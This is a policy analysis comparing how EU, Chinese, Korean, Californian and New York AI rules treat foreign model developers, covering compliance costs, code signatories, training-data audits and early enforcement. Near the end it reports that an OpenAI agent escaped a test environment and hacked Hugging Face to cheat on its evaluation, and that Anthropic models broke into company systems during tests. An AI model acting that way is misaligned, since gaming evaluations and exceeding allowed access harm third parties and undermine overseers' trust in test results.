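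South Korea's fines are on hold for now. The Ministry of Science and ICT promised a grace period of at least a year in its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*. Accounts differ on what it covers. AlgeriaTech reports that only the fines are suspended, until 22 January 2027, and that on-site investigations can continue. The International Trade Administration, which is probably the more reliable source, says the ministry will generally defer investigations too, except in exceptional cases. Both accounts can be true if the ministry has kept its power to investigate but mostly chosen not to use it. Either way, the first year will provide little evidence of how South Korea will treat a foreign company that refuses to comply.

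### California and New York

Under California's law, SB 53, a frontier developer is a company that "trained or initiated the training" of a high-compute model, in the words of Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The compute threshold is 10^26 FLOP. The definition does not depend on where the company is based, where it trained the model or whether it sells in California. The law has applied since 1 January 2026.

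California's *SB 53* (2025) requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model and to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from models they use internally. Because some of these duties apply before a developer has sold anything, SB 53 is only partly a market-access rule.

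New York's RAISE Act is more clearly tied to the state, since it applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" there, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The word "deployed" covers a foreign company that offers its model to New Yorkers, and "developed" covers a company that only trains its model in the state. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

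Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version of New York's frontier AI law in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties without enough detail. The amended version, which she signed in March 2026, closely follows California's law. It mainly adds a requirement that developers file disclosures with the state, as the law firm Davis Polk explains, and gives New York's Department of Financial Services the power to write and enforce further rules.

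The amendments also replaced a compute-based test for large developers with California's revenue test and cut the maximum fines. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives the new limits as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million. California's limit is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue.

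Neither state requires a foreign developer to appoint a local representative. Their written duties therefore treat foreign and domestic developers more equally than the EU's or Korea's do, but they may be harder to enforce abroad. An American court can hear a case against a foreign company only if the company has enough connection with the place where the court sits. Selling subscriptions to Californians would probably be enough. California also relies on fines and cannot take a model off the market under SB 53, so a company with no American assets could ignore California more safely than it could ignore the CAC.

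### Does a Chinese developer fall within the state laws?

A Chinese developer would first need to cross the compute threshold, and published figures don't clearly show that any has. DeepSeek-V3 used about a thirtieth of the threshold amount. Newer Chinese models may have used far more compute, but their developers don't always publish enough to estimate how much.

Alibaba takes in more than $100 billion a year, so it would become a large frontier developer under California's definition as soon as it began training a model above the compute threshold. California could probably collect a fine from Alibaba, which has a cloud business in the United States. DeepSeek has no comparable American business, and its revenue may be too low for it to qualify as a large developer.

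For now, the state laws mostly burden American companies, because those companies train the largest models. South Korea uses the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but Korean developers probably train well below it, so the safety duties in Article 32 will fall mainly on foreign developers.

### Federal pre-emption

Congress could override, or pre-empt, the state laws. As far as public reports show, it had not done so by early December 2026, and both laws still stood.

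On 11 December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the agencies have to persuade a court, or Congress has to act.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would suspend some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Federal law would instead require large developers to address and disclose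 catastrophic risks. The wording seems to cover California's training-based law more clearly than a law about deployment, so New York might try to defend part of the RAISE Act.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and allow the federal government to block unsafe models. If that power covered foreign models offered to Americans, the United States would have a market-access rule with a much stronger sanction than a $1 million fine. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

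### The five regimes compared

In the EU, South Korea, California and New York, a foreign developer can launch without prior approval if it meets its duties, though some American governments separately ban particular Chinese models. China is closed in practice to the general chatbots and APIs of the leading American developers, but partly open to a device maker that accepts local servers, filters and partners.

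| Regime | Trigger | Threshold for the heaviest duties | Required only of foreign developers | Main sanctions | Access in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Placing a model on the EU market | 10^25 FLOP, or designation | Authorised representative | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal | Open with conditions |
| China | Offering a generative AI service to the public in mainland China | Ability to influence or mobilise the public | Compliance with foreign-investment limits | Blocking or suspension | Closed in practice to American chatbots and APIs |
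| South Korea | AI that affects users in Korea | 10^26 FLOP, or high-impact use | Domestic agent, for larger companies | Fine of up to 30 million won (on hold); suspension | Open with conditions |
| California | Training a frontier model | 10^26 FLOP and revenue above $500 million | Nothing | Fine of up to $1 million per violation | Open with conditions |
| New York (from January 2027) | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state | 10^26 FLOP and revenue above $500 million | Nothing | Fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Open with conditions |

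## Do the same duties cost domestic and foreign developers the same?

The same duties usually don't burden domestic and foreign developers equally. The same compliance cost is larger relative to sales for a developer that sells less in the regulated market, and in Europe that developer will often be domestic.

### Four kinds of cost

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) divides compliance costs into administrative ones, such as paperwork, and substantive ones, such as re-engineering a product to meet a standard. Asking what makes each cost grow is more useful for comparing developers.

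Some costs, such as testing and documentation, are fixed for each model, however many customers it has. Most of the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models carry fixed costs like these, and a foreign provider's authorised representative adds another modest one. A developer with several related models can spread part of the fixed cost across them. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a company that trains a large, a medium and a small model together. If the company can show that the largest is safe and applies similar safeguards to the others, it can apparently reuse much of the work.

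Other costs grow with sales. A developer may run a safety filter on every request, investigate reports of misuse and answer questions from companies that build products on its model. If this work costs every developer 2% of its sales, small and large sellers bear the same relative burden.

A developer that delays a launch to finish its tests and paperwork loses sales in the meantime. The EU doesn't make developers wait for approval, but companies that follow the Code of Practice must give the AI Office a report on a model by the time they release it, as *The EU Code of Practice* explains. An unfinished report can therefore hold up a launch. A few weeks matter more for AI models than for most products, because a model can lose its technical lead within months. A foreign developer can reduce the loss by launching at home first. A French developer could launch first in America, but more of its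 existing customers are probably in Europe.

The fourth cost is the risk of losing secrets. A developer may have to show EU officials its source code and weights, and it must publish a summary of its training data, which competitors can read. The Act requires officials to keep confidential information secret, but it could still be leaked or stolen. If a leak would cost a developer €2 billion in worldwide business and has a 0.5% chance of happening, the expected loss is €10 million, whether the developer sells €1 billion a year in the EU or €20 million. The risk works like a fixed cost, though it is larger for developers with more valuable secrets and smaller for those that publish their weights anyway.

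### Why fixed costs favour the biggest seller

In an invented example, three developers each pay €10 million a year to comply with a country's safety rules. Before that payment, each keeps 40% of its local sales as profit. Its local profit is therefore

profit = 0.4 × local sales − €10 million.

| Developer | Local sales | Profit before compliance | Profit after compliance | Compliance cost as a share of sales |
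|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic firm | €50 million | €20 million | €10 million | 20% |
| Foreign giant | €1 billion | €400 million | €390 million | 1% |
| Foreign entrant | €20 million | €8 million | −€2 million | 50% |

The entrant leaves, and so will any other foreign developer that sells less than €25 million in the country, unless it expects its sales there to grow. At a 40% margin, €25 million in sales just covers the fixed cost. A developer's wealth elsewhere makes little difference to this decision, because even one that earns €10 billion a year at home has no reason to lose €2 million here.

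The domestic firm stays but loses half its profit, while the giant loses 2.5% of its profit and has far more left to spend on research or price cuts. The domestic firm may recover some of its loss by winning the entrant's customers. Half of them would bring it €10 million in sales and €4 million in profit. If the giant wins them all, the rule will have cut the market from three developers to two, with the foreign one stronger.

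If the cost rises to €25 million, the domestic firm loses €5 million a year. A foreign developer in the same position could withdraw and rely on its home market, but the domestic firm is already in its home market. It could try to sell more abroad, but as a foreign entrant it would face new fixed costs in each country.

The example treats the whole €10 million as an extra expense. A developer that already runs the same tests for its own reasons or for another government pays less, and the largest developers are the most likely to already run these tests.

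### Estimates for high-risk systems

Most published cost figures are for the Act's high-risk AI systems, which are finished products for sensitive uses such as hiring. These figures don't apply to developers of general-purpose models.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats two widely quoted figures from earlier work: up to €400,000 to bring some systems and models into compliance, and up to 17% on top of development costs. The first seems to depend largely on whether a company already has a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, checking and correcting its products. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment put the cost of such a system at roughly €330,000 and the cost of technical documentation at only €20,000 to €30,000, according to The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023).

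Ben Mueller's study for the Center for Data Innovation included the quality management system in its cost estimate. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff left it out of theirs on the grounds that most companies making AI systems already had one. Both could be right about different companies, since an established maker of medical devices has had such procedures for years and a start-up usually hasn't. The same duty may therefore cost the device maker very little and the start-up several hundred thousand euros.

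The official assessment also calculated compliance costs as a fixed proportion of the total value of the AI market, according to *The AI Act* (2022), an analysis of the law's cost for small and medium-sized companies. That method assumes costs rise in line with the market, so it can't show whether they fall hardest on small sellers. The 2022 analysis instead modelled one company with 150 employees, €23.2 million in revenue and €3.4 million in spending on AI research and development. A €400,000 compliance bill would be less than 2% of that company's revenue but nearly 12% of its AI research and development budget.

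All these figures are forecasts. The July 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties, so there are no accounts yet from companies that have had to meet them.

### Estimates for general-purpose models

The only detailed estimate of compliance costs for general-purpose models appears to come from The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit. In December 2023 it calculated the extra cost of complying with Article 28b, a rule the European Parliament had proposed for what the final Act calls general-purpose models. It used public data and interviews with experts from AI companies and testing organisations.

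In the calculation, the developer of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP spends about €362,500 on internal evaluations, which take five employees three months at San Francisco salaries. It spends about €101,000 more on outside evaluators, including the expected cost of a second evaluation if the model fails, and €360,000 on documentation and a quality management system. For larger models, the evaluations take longer and failure is more likely, but the documentation costs the same.

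| Training compute | Total investment in the model | Estimated compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

From the smallest model to the largest, investment grows about 33-fold while the compliance cost grows by about 70%. On these assumptions, compliance is a low and almost entirely fixed cost. A foreign developer with a 40% margin would need only about €2.5 million a year in EU sales to cover €1 million in compliance costs, so few would leave the EU market because of those costs alone.

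The estimate probably makes the rules look cheaper than they are. The Future Society, which produced it, was arguing for stricter rules. It compared compliance costs with the full price of the chips, which a developer can use again for its next model. The European Commission puts the cost of training a model at 10^25 FLOP at tens of millions of euros. Against a €50 million training run, €1 million is 2%, which is still small. More seriously, the estimate leaves out the cost of securing model weights and reporting serious incidents, both of which the final Act requires of providers of the most capable models. It also leaves out the cost of delay and the risk to secrets. If the true cost were ten times higher, a developer would need €25 million in EU sales, as in the invented example.

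New York's law offers a rough comparison. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several leading language models to read the RAISE bill as it stood in June 2025 and estimate how many hours of work it would require of one developer. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At 2,000 working hours a year, the first-year work would take roughly half to one and a half full-time employees. The state has since amended the law, and these estimates are weak evidence of what a company will spend. In an earlier exercise, *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the U.S*, Rinehart found that language models predicted much higher costs than official sources for two other sets of rules, and inferred that officials had underestimated, though the models may have overestimated.

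How much a rule adds to a developer's costs depends on what the developer already does. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* compares the safety measures in a draft of the Code with the published commitments and practices of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta. A company that already takes these measures mainly has to pay for evidence that it does, while a newcomer also has to build the testing programme. The companies with the most developed programmes are mostly American, so in this respect the Code may cost a new European developer more than its established foreign rivals.

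There seems to be no good public estimate of what the final Act's model duties cost, and none compares domestic with foreign developers. The Commission's research centre has conceded that only implementation can show "how compliance burdens are distributed across firms of different sizes", according to *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) by the law firm King & Spalding. The firm, writing for companies outside the EU, argues that they bear a heavier burden because compliance means dealing with EU institutions and standards bodies designed mainly for European participants. That is plausible for a small foreign company but less convincing for Google or Microsoft, which have large offices in Brussels.

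### What European companies report

The best account of how companies experience the Act is *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), which reports on 15 interviews from September and October 2025 and a workshop with 15 participants. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the study, and the German AI Association, an industry body, supported it. The interviewees came from small and large companies in fields such as banking, health care and car making, and from civil society groups. The researchers chose them for variety, so the answers don't show how common each problem is.

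Smaller companies gave examples of the fixed-cost problem. The head of a health technology company said that a start-up making a high-risk product must hire a regulatory officer from day one, alongside its chief technology officer. A legal technology company expected a heavy financial burden from expert opinions and changes to its internal processes. Larger companies more often said they were already building compliance into their existing departments.

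Some interviewees also saw customers moving towards large suppliers, which they assumed were more likely to comply. A manager at the forklift maker Jungheinrich said that Adobe and Microsoft offered a solid basis, while many smaller software vendors had major shortcomings. If that is common, the Act can shift sales to American companies even when a smaller European competitor fully complies, as several companies feared.

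Others gave reasons to doubt that the Act is a burden overall. SAP, Europe's largest software company, preferred one EU law to 27 national ones, each of which would have brought its own fixed costs. Civil society representatives denied that the Act threatened Europe's competitiveness, and one accused companies of causing delays and then citing them as a reason to reopen the law.

The interviews mostly concerned high-risk systems. The study supports the claim that small firms find compliance harder, but it has no matching group of American or Chinese companies, so it can't show that European firms find compliance harder than foreign firms of the same size.

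### What happened to profits under the GDPR

Better numbers exist for the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018. It is also a market-access rule, because it applies to companies outside the EU that target people there.

The most directly relevant study is Frey and Presidente's *Privacy regulation and firm performance* (2024). They used data from 2011 to 2020 on 276,638 companies with patents in 31 countries outside the EU. For each industry in each country, they calculated the share of output that went to EU consumers in 2010. They then tested whether profits changed more after 2018 in industries that had sold more to EU consumers. For example, if software makers in one country sold 20% of their output to EU consumers and those in another sold 1%, the GDPR should have hurt the first group more.

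Technology companies' profits fell by 2.1% for a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to EU consumers, while their sales did not change significantly. This suggests that the companies kept their customers but paid more to serve them. Wage bills rose by about 10% and one-off expenses by more than a fifth, which fits this explanation, but ordinary operating expenses barely changed. The loss of profit was no longer statistically significant from 2019 on, as one would expect if companies had mainly paid to set up new systems.

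Frey and Presidente also examined EU companies separately and again found higher costs without lower sales. They did not test whether domestic or foreign companies lost more, so the study shows that both groups' costs rose but not whether the rule gave either group a competitive advantage.

The results by company size are mixed. When the researchers measured size by number of employees, the fall in profits was about two percentage points larger for small companies. By total assets, only small companies had a statistically significant fall in profits. By sales, there was no difference. The data overrepresent large companies, which may hide part of the effect. Frey and Presidente advise caution about these results and don't claim to have proved that the GDPR caused the fall in profits. *The GDPR effect*, an earlier version of the paper, put the average fall at 8% of profits and 2% of sales,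 so the size of the effect seems to depend a good deal on the method.

### What happened to competition under the GDPR

Four other studies examined how the GDPR affected suppliers, app makers and start-ups.

Websites buy services such as advertising and visitor statistics from web technology vendors. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the vendors used by more than 27,000 leading websites. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the websites cut their use of vendors by 15% for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and the market became about 17% more concentrated. Most of this change had faded by the end of 2018.

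In *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found rising concentration. Most vendors lost market share, while Google gained. Websites serving audiences outside the EU also cut their connections to vendors, although they had no duty to do so. The main winner from a European law was an American company, even though it had the same duties as its European competitors. Size and reputation seem to have mattered more than nationality.

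The GDPR may also have reduced the number of products on the market. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) examined 4.1 million apps in the Google Play store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Developers now had to ask permission before using personal data for targeted advertising and let users see, correct and erase their data (NBER, *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations*). Using a model of the app market, Janßen and colleagues estimated that the law reduced the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run, not counting the value of better privacy.

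The figure for departures is probably too high. The study had no comparison group of apps that the GDPR didn't affect, so the law's effect is hard to separate from that of other changes in the store at the same time. The fall in new apps is more worrying for competition, because new apps could grow into rivals to the large companies, but the estimate of that fall has the same weakness.

Investors may have reacted too. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) found that venture investment in EU technology companies fell relative to investment in American ones after the GDPR took effect. In an early version of the study, they estimated the drop in the number of deals at about 18%. American start-ups that sold to Europeans also had to follow the GDPR, but they could grow at home first, while European start-ups usually had to comply from their first customer. The study covered a short period, so some investors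 may only have been waiting to see how the law would work.

### From websites to model developers

Leading AI developers are unlikely to withdraw their products as many app developers did under the GDPR. The GDPR applies even to a single programmer with a free game, for whom a few thousand euros can decide whether to keep it available, while the AI Act's heaviest model duties apply to a small group of companies that can pay tens of millions for one training run. Many of the apps that disappeared probably earned little, whereas a leading AI developer would give up a large market by leaving the EU.

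The GDPR restricted the use of personal data, which advertising companies need. The AI Act's duties for model providers mostly require tests, security and disclosure, and leave developers free to sell the same kind of product. The GDPR's paperwork and staffing costs are therefore a better guide to the AI Act's effects than its restrictions on data are.

The preference for large suppliers should apply to AI as well. A website that sent visitors' data to a careless vendor could get into trouble itself, so it had a reason to choose a well-known one. A European hospital that builds a product on another developer's model has a similar reason, since it depends on that developer for information about how the model works. Investors also have a reason to prefer an American start-up that can postpone entering Europe over a European one that must comply at once.

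Compliance costs may last longer for AI than they did under the GDPR. A company that has built a system for deleting customers' data can keep using it for years, but an AI developer has to evaluate and document each new model. Many developers release several a year.

AI may reduce these recurring costs. O'Keefe and Frazier, who say they are generally on opposite sides of the AI regulation debate, expect AI systems to take over many compliance tasks, such as testing models, watching for incidents, writing reports and answering regulators. Some developers already use AI to search for weaknesses in their models. Physical tasks such as guarding a data centre would remain expensive. Cheaper compliance would help small sellers most, because the fixed cost takes a larger share of their income.

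O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that governments could pass a rule now that takes effect only once AI tools have brought the cost of compliance below a set level. This would protect small developers from the years when compliance is most expensive. But dangerous models may arrive before compliance becomes cheap enough, in which case the rule would not yet be in force.

### When several governments ask for the same thing

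A developer that sells in several countries can pay similar fixed costs several times. For a single large model, it may have to write a safety framework and a model report for the EU, a framework and a transparency report for California, and a risk management plan for South Korea. New York will also require disclosures from January 2027. Much of the content will be the same, but the definitions, formats and deadlines differ.

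Each new set of rules should add less cost than the first. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills with foreign and voluntary rules up to June 2026, found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did had become law. A developer with one good set of internal documents can probably adapt them for several governments.

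Requirements also overlap within a single jurisdiction. The bank N26 told Hacker and colleagues that one of the AI Act's assessments overlapped by roughly 90% with what German banking rules already required. SAP pointed out that a company may have to report the same incident under the AI Act, the Data Act and cybersecurity law.

When countries' safety rules overlap, the burden falls mostly on developers that sell in many countries. A French developer that sells only in the EU doesn't need to complete California's paperwork. A large American developer that sells in both places does, but it can spread the cost over much larger sales. Overlapping rules are hardest on a small developer trying to expand abroad, wherever it is based.

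### Mutual recognition

Governments could reduce duplicate costs through mutual recognition, which means accepting each other's tests or reports. In its simplest form, several regulators accept the same document, such as one incident report. In a more ambitious form, a regulator accepts test results from an approved foreign laboratory but applies its own standard to them. In the most ambitious form, regulators treat a developer that obeys one country's law as having obeyed the other's.

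There are precedents for one jurisdiction accepting another's safety checks. The EU and the United States rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories, so a factory usually doesn't need two inspections. The AI Act allows testing bodies from countries that have an agreement with the EU to assess high-risk systems. Under a narrow, one-way provision in SB 53, California can accept compliance with a suitable federal rule on incident reporting instead of its own. Okoro and Radeljić call for approaches that let organisations outside the EU demonstrate readiness without building a separate compliance system for each market.

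Mutual recognition could save developers a lot of money. Suppose that, of the €10 million each developer paid in the earlier example, €7 million went on tests that other governments also require. A developer that sells in four such countries would pay €40 million without mutual recognition. With it, the developer would pay €7 million once and €3 million in each country, or €19 million in total.

Under mutual recognition, the foreign entrant, which lost €2 million a year, can use the tests it has already paid for at home. Entering the new market now costs it only €3 million, so it makes a profit of €5 million and stays. The foreign giant also saves €7 million. The domestic firm sells only in this market, so it saves nothing, and it now faces a competitor that would otherwise have left. Mutual recognition gives customers more choice and removes a disadvantage for small foreign developers, but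 it doesn't help a small domestic firm until that firm begins to export.

Accepting test results from foreign laboratories also creates safety risks. Developers may take their models to the most lenient laboratory, and a government that wants their business has a reason to keep its laboratories lenient. Regulators can limit these risks by inspecting foreign laboratories and keeping the right to repeat a test, though each repeated test reduces the savings.

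A second test can also catch what the first one missed. If two independent laboratories each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability, the chance that both miss it is 4% (0.2 × 0.2). In practice the benefit is smaller, because laboratories that use similar methods tend to miss the same things.

Some rules differ so much between countries that a regulator could accept little of the compliance work done for another country. The EU's heaviest duties begin at a tenth of the computing threshold that California and South Korea use, so a model between the two thresholds may have no Californian or Korean report for the EU to accept. China's tests for political content can't replace a test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons.

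The first agreements to accept each other's safety tests would probably be between governments that trust each other. An American developer might then test its model once for both the United States and Europe, while a Chinese developer with an equally safe model would pay for a second set of tests. Europe could avoid this by approving individual laboratories in any country, but its officials would have to inspect a laboratory in Hangzhou before relying on its results.

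## Are the EU rules followed and enforced equally across American, Chinese and European developers?

American and European developers have signed the EU's voluntary AI codes far more often than Chinese ones, but it isn't clear that they follow the binding rules any better. Companies from all three places publish thin summaries of their training data, and some publish none. Enforcement began four months ago, and so far regulators have only sent companies questions. The only companies publicly reported to have received them are OpenAI and Anthropic, both American.

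### Who has signed the codes

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole Code of Practice for general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They include most of the large American developers, along with Mistral and smaller European companies such as Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the major Chinese developers have not signed.

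Since 2 August 2026 the AI Act has required companies to mark AI-generated content. The European Commission's separate code on how to do this had 266 signatories by 18 November. The part for companies that supply generative AI had 103 signatories and the part for companies that use it had 219, with some signing both. The best-known Chinese signatory is Lenovo, which mainly makes computers.

| Developer | Code of Practice for models | Labelling code |
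|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Signed | Signed |
| Amazon | Signed | Not signed |
| Meta | Not signed | Signed |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | Not signed |
| Mistral | Signed | Signed |
| Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent | Not signed | Not signed |

Companies can lawfully decline to sign either code, and their duties under the Act stay the same. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code of Practice, saying that the Code went further than the Act. The signatures therefore show only which companies have accepted the Commission's preferred way of proving compliance.

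Developers that don't sign the Code of Practice don't get a seat on the taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply it. No major Chinese developer is on the taskforce, so American and European companies will have more influence over what the Code means in practice.

Chinese developers may also have domestic reasons for not signing. In *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, Zhang Ying argues that developers signing the labelling code to win European business might run into Chinese limits on sending advanced model weights abroad. Those that don't sign face higher compliance costs in Europe. This is a commentator's view, not an explanation from the companies.

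### An audit of training-data summaries

Outsiders can check compliance with very few of the Act's duties for model providers, because most of the paperwork goes to the AI Office in confidence. The main exception is the public summary of training content, which is meant to let copyright holders find out whether a developer has trained on their work.

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin has been collecting and grading these summaries. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the method. The auditors answer 242 questions about each summary, such as whether it gives the provider's contact details and whether its links work. They then calculate one score for transparency (whether the information is present and clear) and another for usefulness (whether people can find it and act on it).

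Each question has a weight between 1 and 25. In a section with only two questions, weighted 25 and 1, a summary that satisfied only the first would score 25 out of 26, or 96%, while one that satisfied only the second would score 4%. According to the AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology*, an A requires at least 90% and a C at least 50%. A C means the summary has major limitations and is not really transparent or useful.

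The grades are imperfect evidence of compliance. The auditors chose the weights themselves, and different weights could change the rankings. They also assume that what a provider writes is correct unless the summary contradicts itself, so a company could get an A for a complete, well-organised document that was false. The auditors regard a low grade as a sign of a possible breach, but only the Commission and the courts can decide whether a summary satisfies the law.

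### What the auditors found

Most leading developers ignored this duty during its first year, when the Commission could not yet enforce it. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticised OpenAI, Google and Mistral for releasing new models without meaningful summaries, even though all three had signed the Code of Practice. By 12 January 2026 the Dublin auditors had found only five summaries. Four passed, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Swiss model Apertus, while Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. Blankvoort and colleagues argued in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) that if small open-source teams could publish adequate summaries, well-funded laboratories could too.

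Many more summaries appeared around the start of enforcement on 2 August. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), posted five days later, reported 39 summaries and 20 models that seemed to need one but had none. The auditors had graded 38 of the summaries, and the typical grade was a C for transparency and between a C and a D for usefulness. They found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax.

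That last finding is now out of date. By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* covered 80 summaries, including several from Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek as well as MiniMax. The auditors had graded 64 of them. The table shows the range of grades for each developer's models.

| Developer | Based in | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | France | A to A+ | A+ |
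| Mistral | France | C | C |
| Nvidia | United States | C+ to B | C+ |
| Google | United States | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | United States | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | United States | C to C+ | D+ |
| xAI | United States | C to C+ | C |
| Meta | United States | C | D+ |
| Microsoft | United States | D to C+ | F to C |
| MiniMax | China | C+ | C |
| Tencent | China | C+ | C |
| ByteDance | China | C | D to D+ |
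| DeepSeek | China | D+ | D+ |

Nationality predicts these grades poorly. Tencent and MiniMax do as well as Google and slightly better than Mistral. DeepSeek does worse than most, but one of Microsoft's older models does worse still. The best grades go mainly to small developers that train on open data and willingly discuss it. Large commercial developers have more to lose by revealing their training data, whether they are European, American or Chinese.

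Signing the Code of Practice doesn't predict good grades either. Nvidia didn't sign and gets better grades than any of the large American developers that did. Meta, which also didn't sign, gets about the same grades as Anthropic, which did.

In August the auditors described some specific failings:

- OpenAI put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its other model documents
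- Google used one document for a whole family of models that it had trained in different ways
- Anthropic wrote that it had collected "some data" up to a given date, without saying what happened after it
- Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain filters for illegal content
- xAI did not mention removing child sexual abuse material
- Mistral did not name the crawlers, the programs that gather web pages for training.

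No provider had listed the websites it crawled, although the official template asks for them.

The number of models without a summary also grew, from 20 in August to 46 in December. Google accounts for 14 of these, Anthropic for six and OpenAI for four, including GPT-5.6 Sol. Among European developers, Black Forest Labs is missing four summaries, the Italian company Almawave three and Mistral two. The auditors found no summaries from IBM, ServiceNow or WRITER, three American companies that signed the Code of Practice. Some of these gaps may be lawful, because a summary for one model can cover another built on the same base. That might explain why OpenAI published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for Sol. Google also releases far more models than most companies, so it has more chances to miss a summary.

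The absence of Chinese models from the December list of missing summaries does not show that Chinese developers comply fully. Alibaba and Moonshot appear on none of the auditors' lists of published or missing summaries. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is reportedly about as capable as the larger American models. Zhang reports that the German company Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen into its design software, so Alibaba can hardly claim that its models are not in Europe. The auditors, who call their list preliminary, have most likely not yet checked these companies properly.

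Chinese developers were slower than American ones to publish, and some apparently still haven't. But American developers were late too, and most published only when the Commission was about to get the power to fine them.

### Four months of enforcement

The AI Office dealt informally with the leading laboratories before it had any powers. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model in spring 2026. Anthropic, meanwhile, came under pressure for not giving EU institutions access to Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. A Commission spokesman promised that officials would get access, if they needed it, once enforcement began in August.

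Two incidents became public in July, just before that date. An OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on its evaluation. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Commission officials said on 31 July that both developers had informed them before going public, according to Foo (2026).

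The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Two days after the requests went out, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that officials wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model's use after release.

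The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen said these companies had not published the training-data form or had not answered earlier informal questions. She said some developers had received no request about safety because the Commission had already been in close contact with them for months.

The requests are the Commission's mildest formal step. A developer that ignores one can expect a second, and if it ignores that too, the Commission can fine it for not answering.

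On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacking incidents. According to Constantin's account of that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Commission sent the two companies further questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, what the companies had changed since, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

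The Act may not cover the incidents. Some lawyers argue that its research exemption applies because the agents escaped during testing, although the Commission favours a broader reading of the Act in its guidelines. If the lawyers are right, the Commission will have little power over any developer's internal tests, wherever the developer is based.

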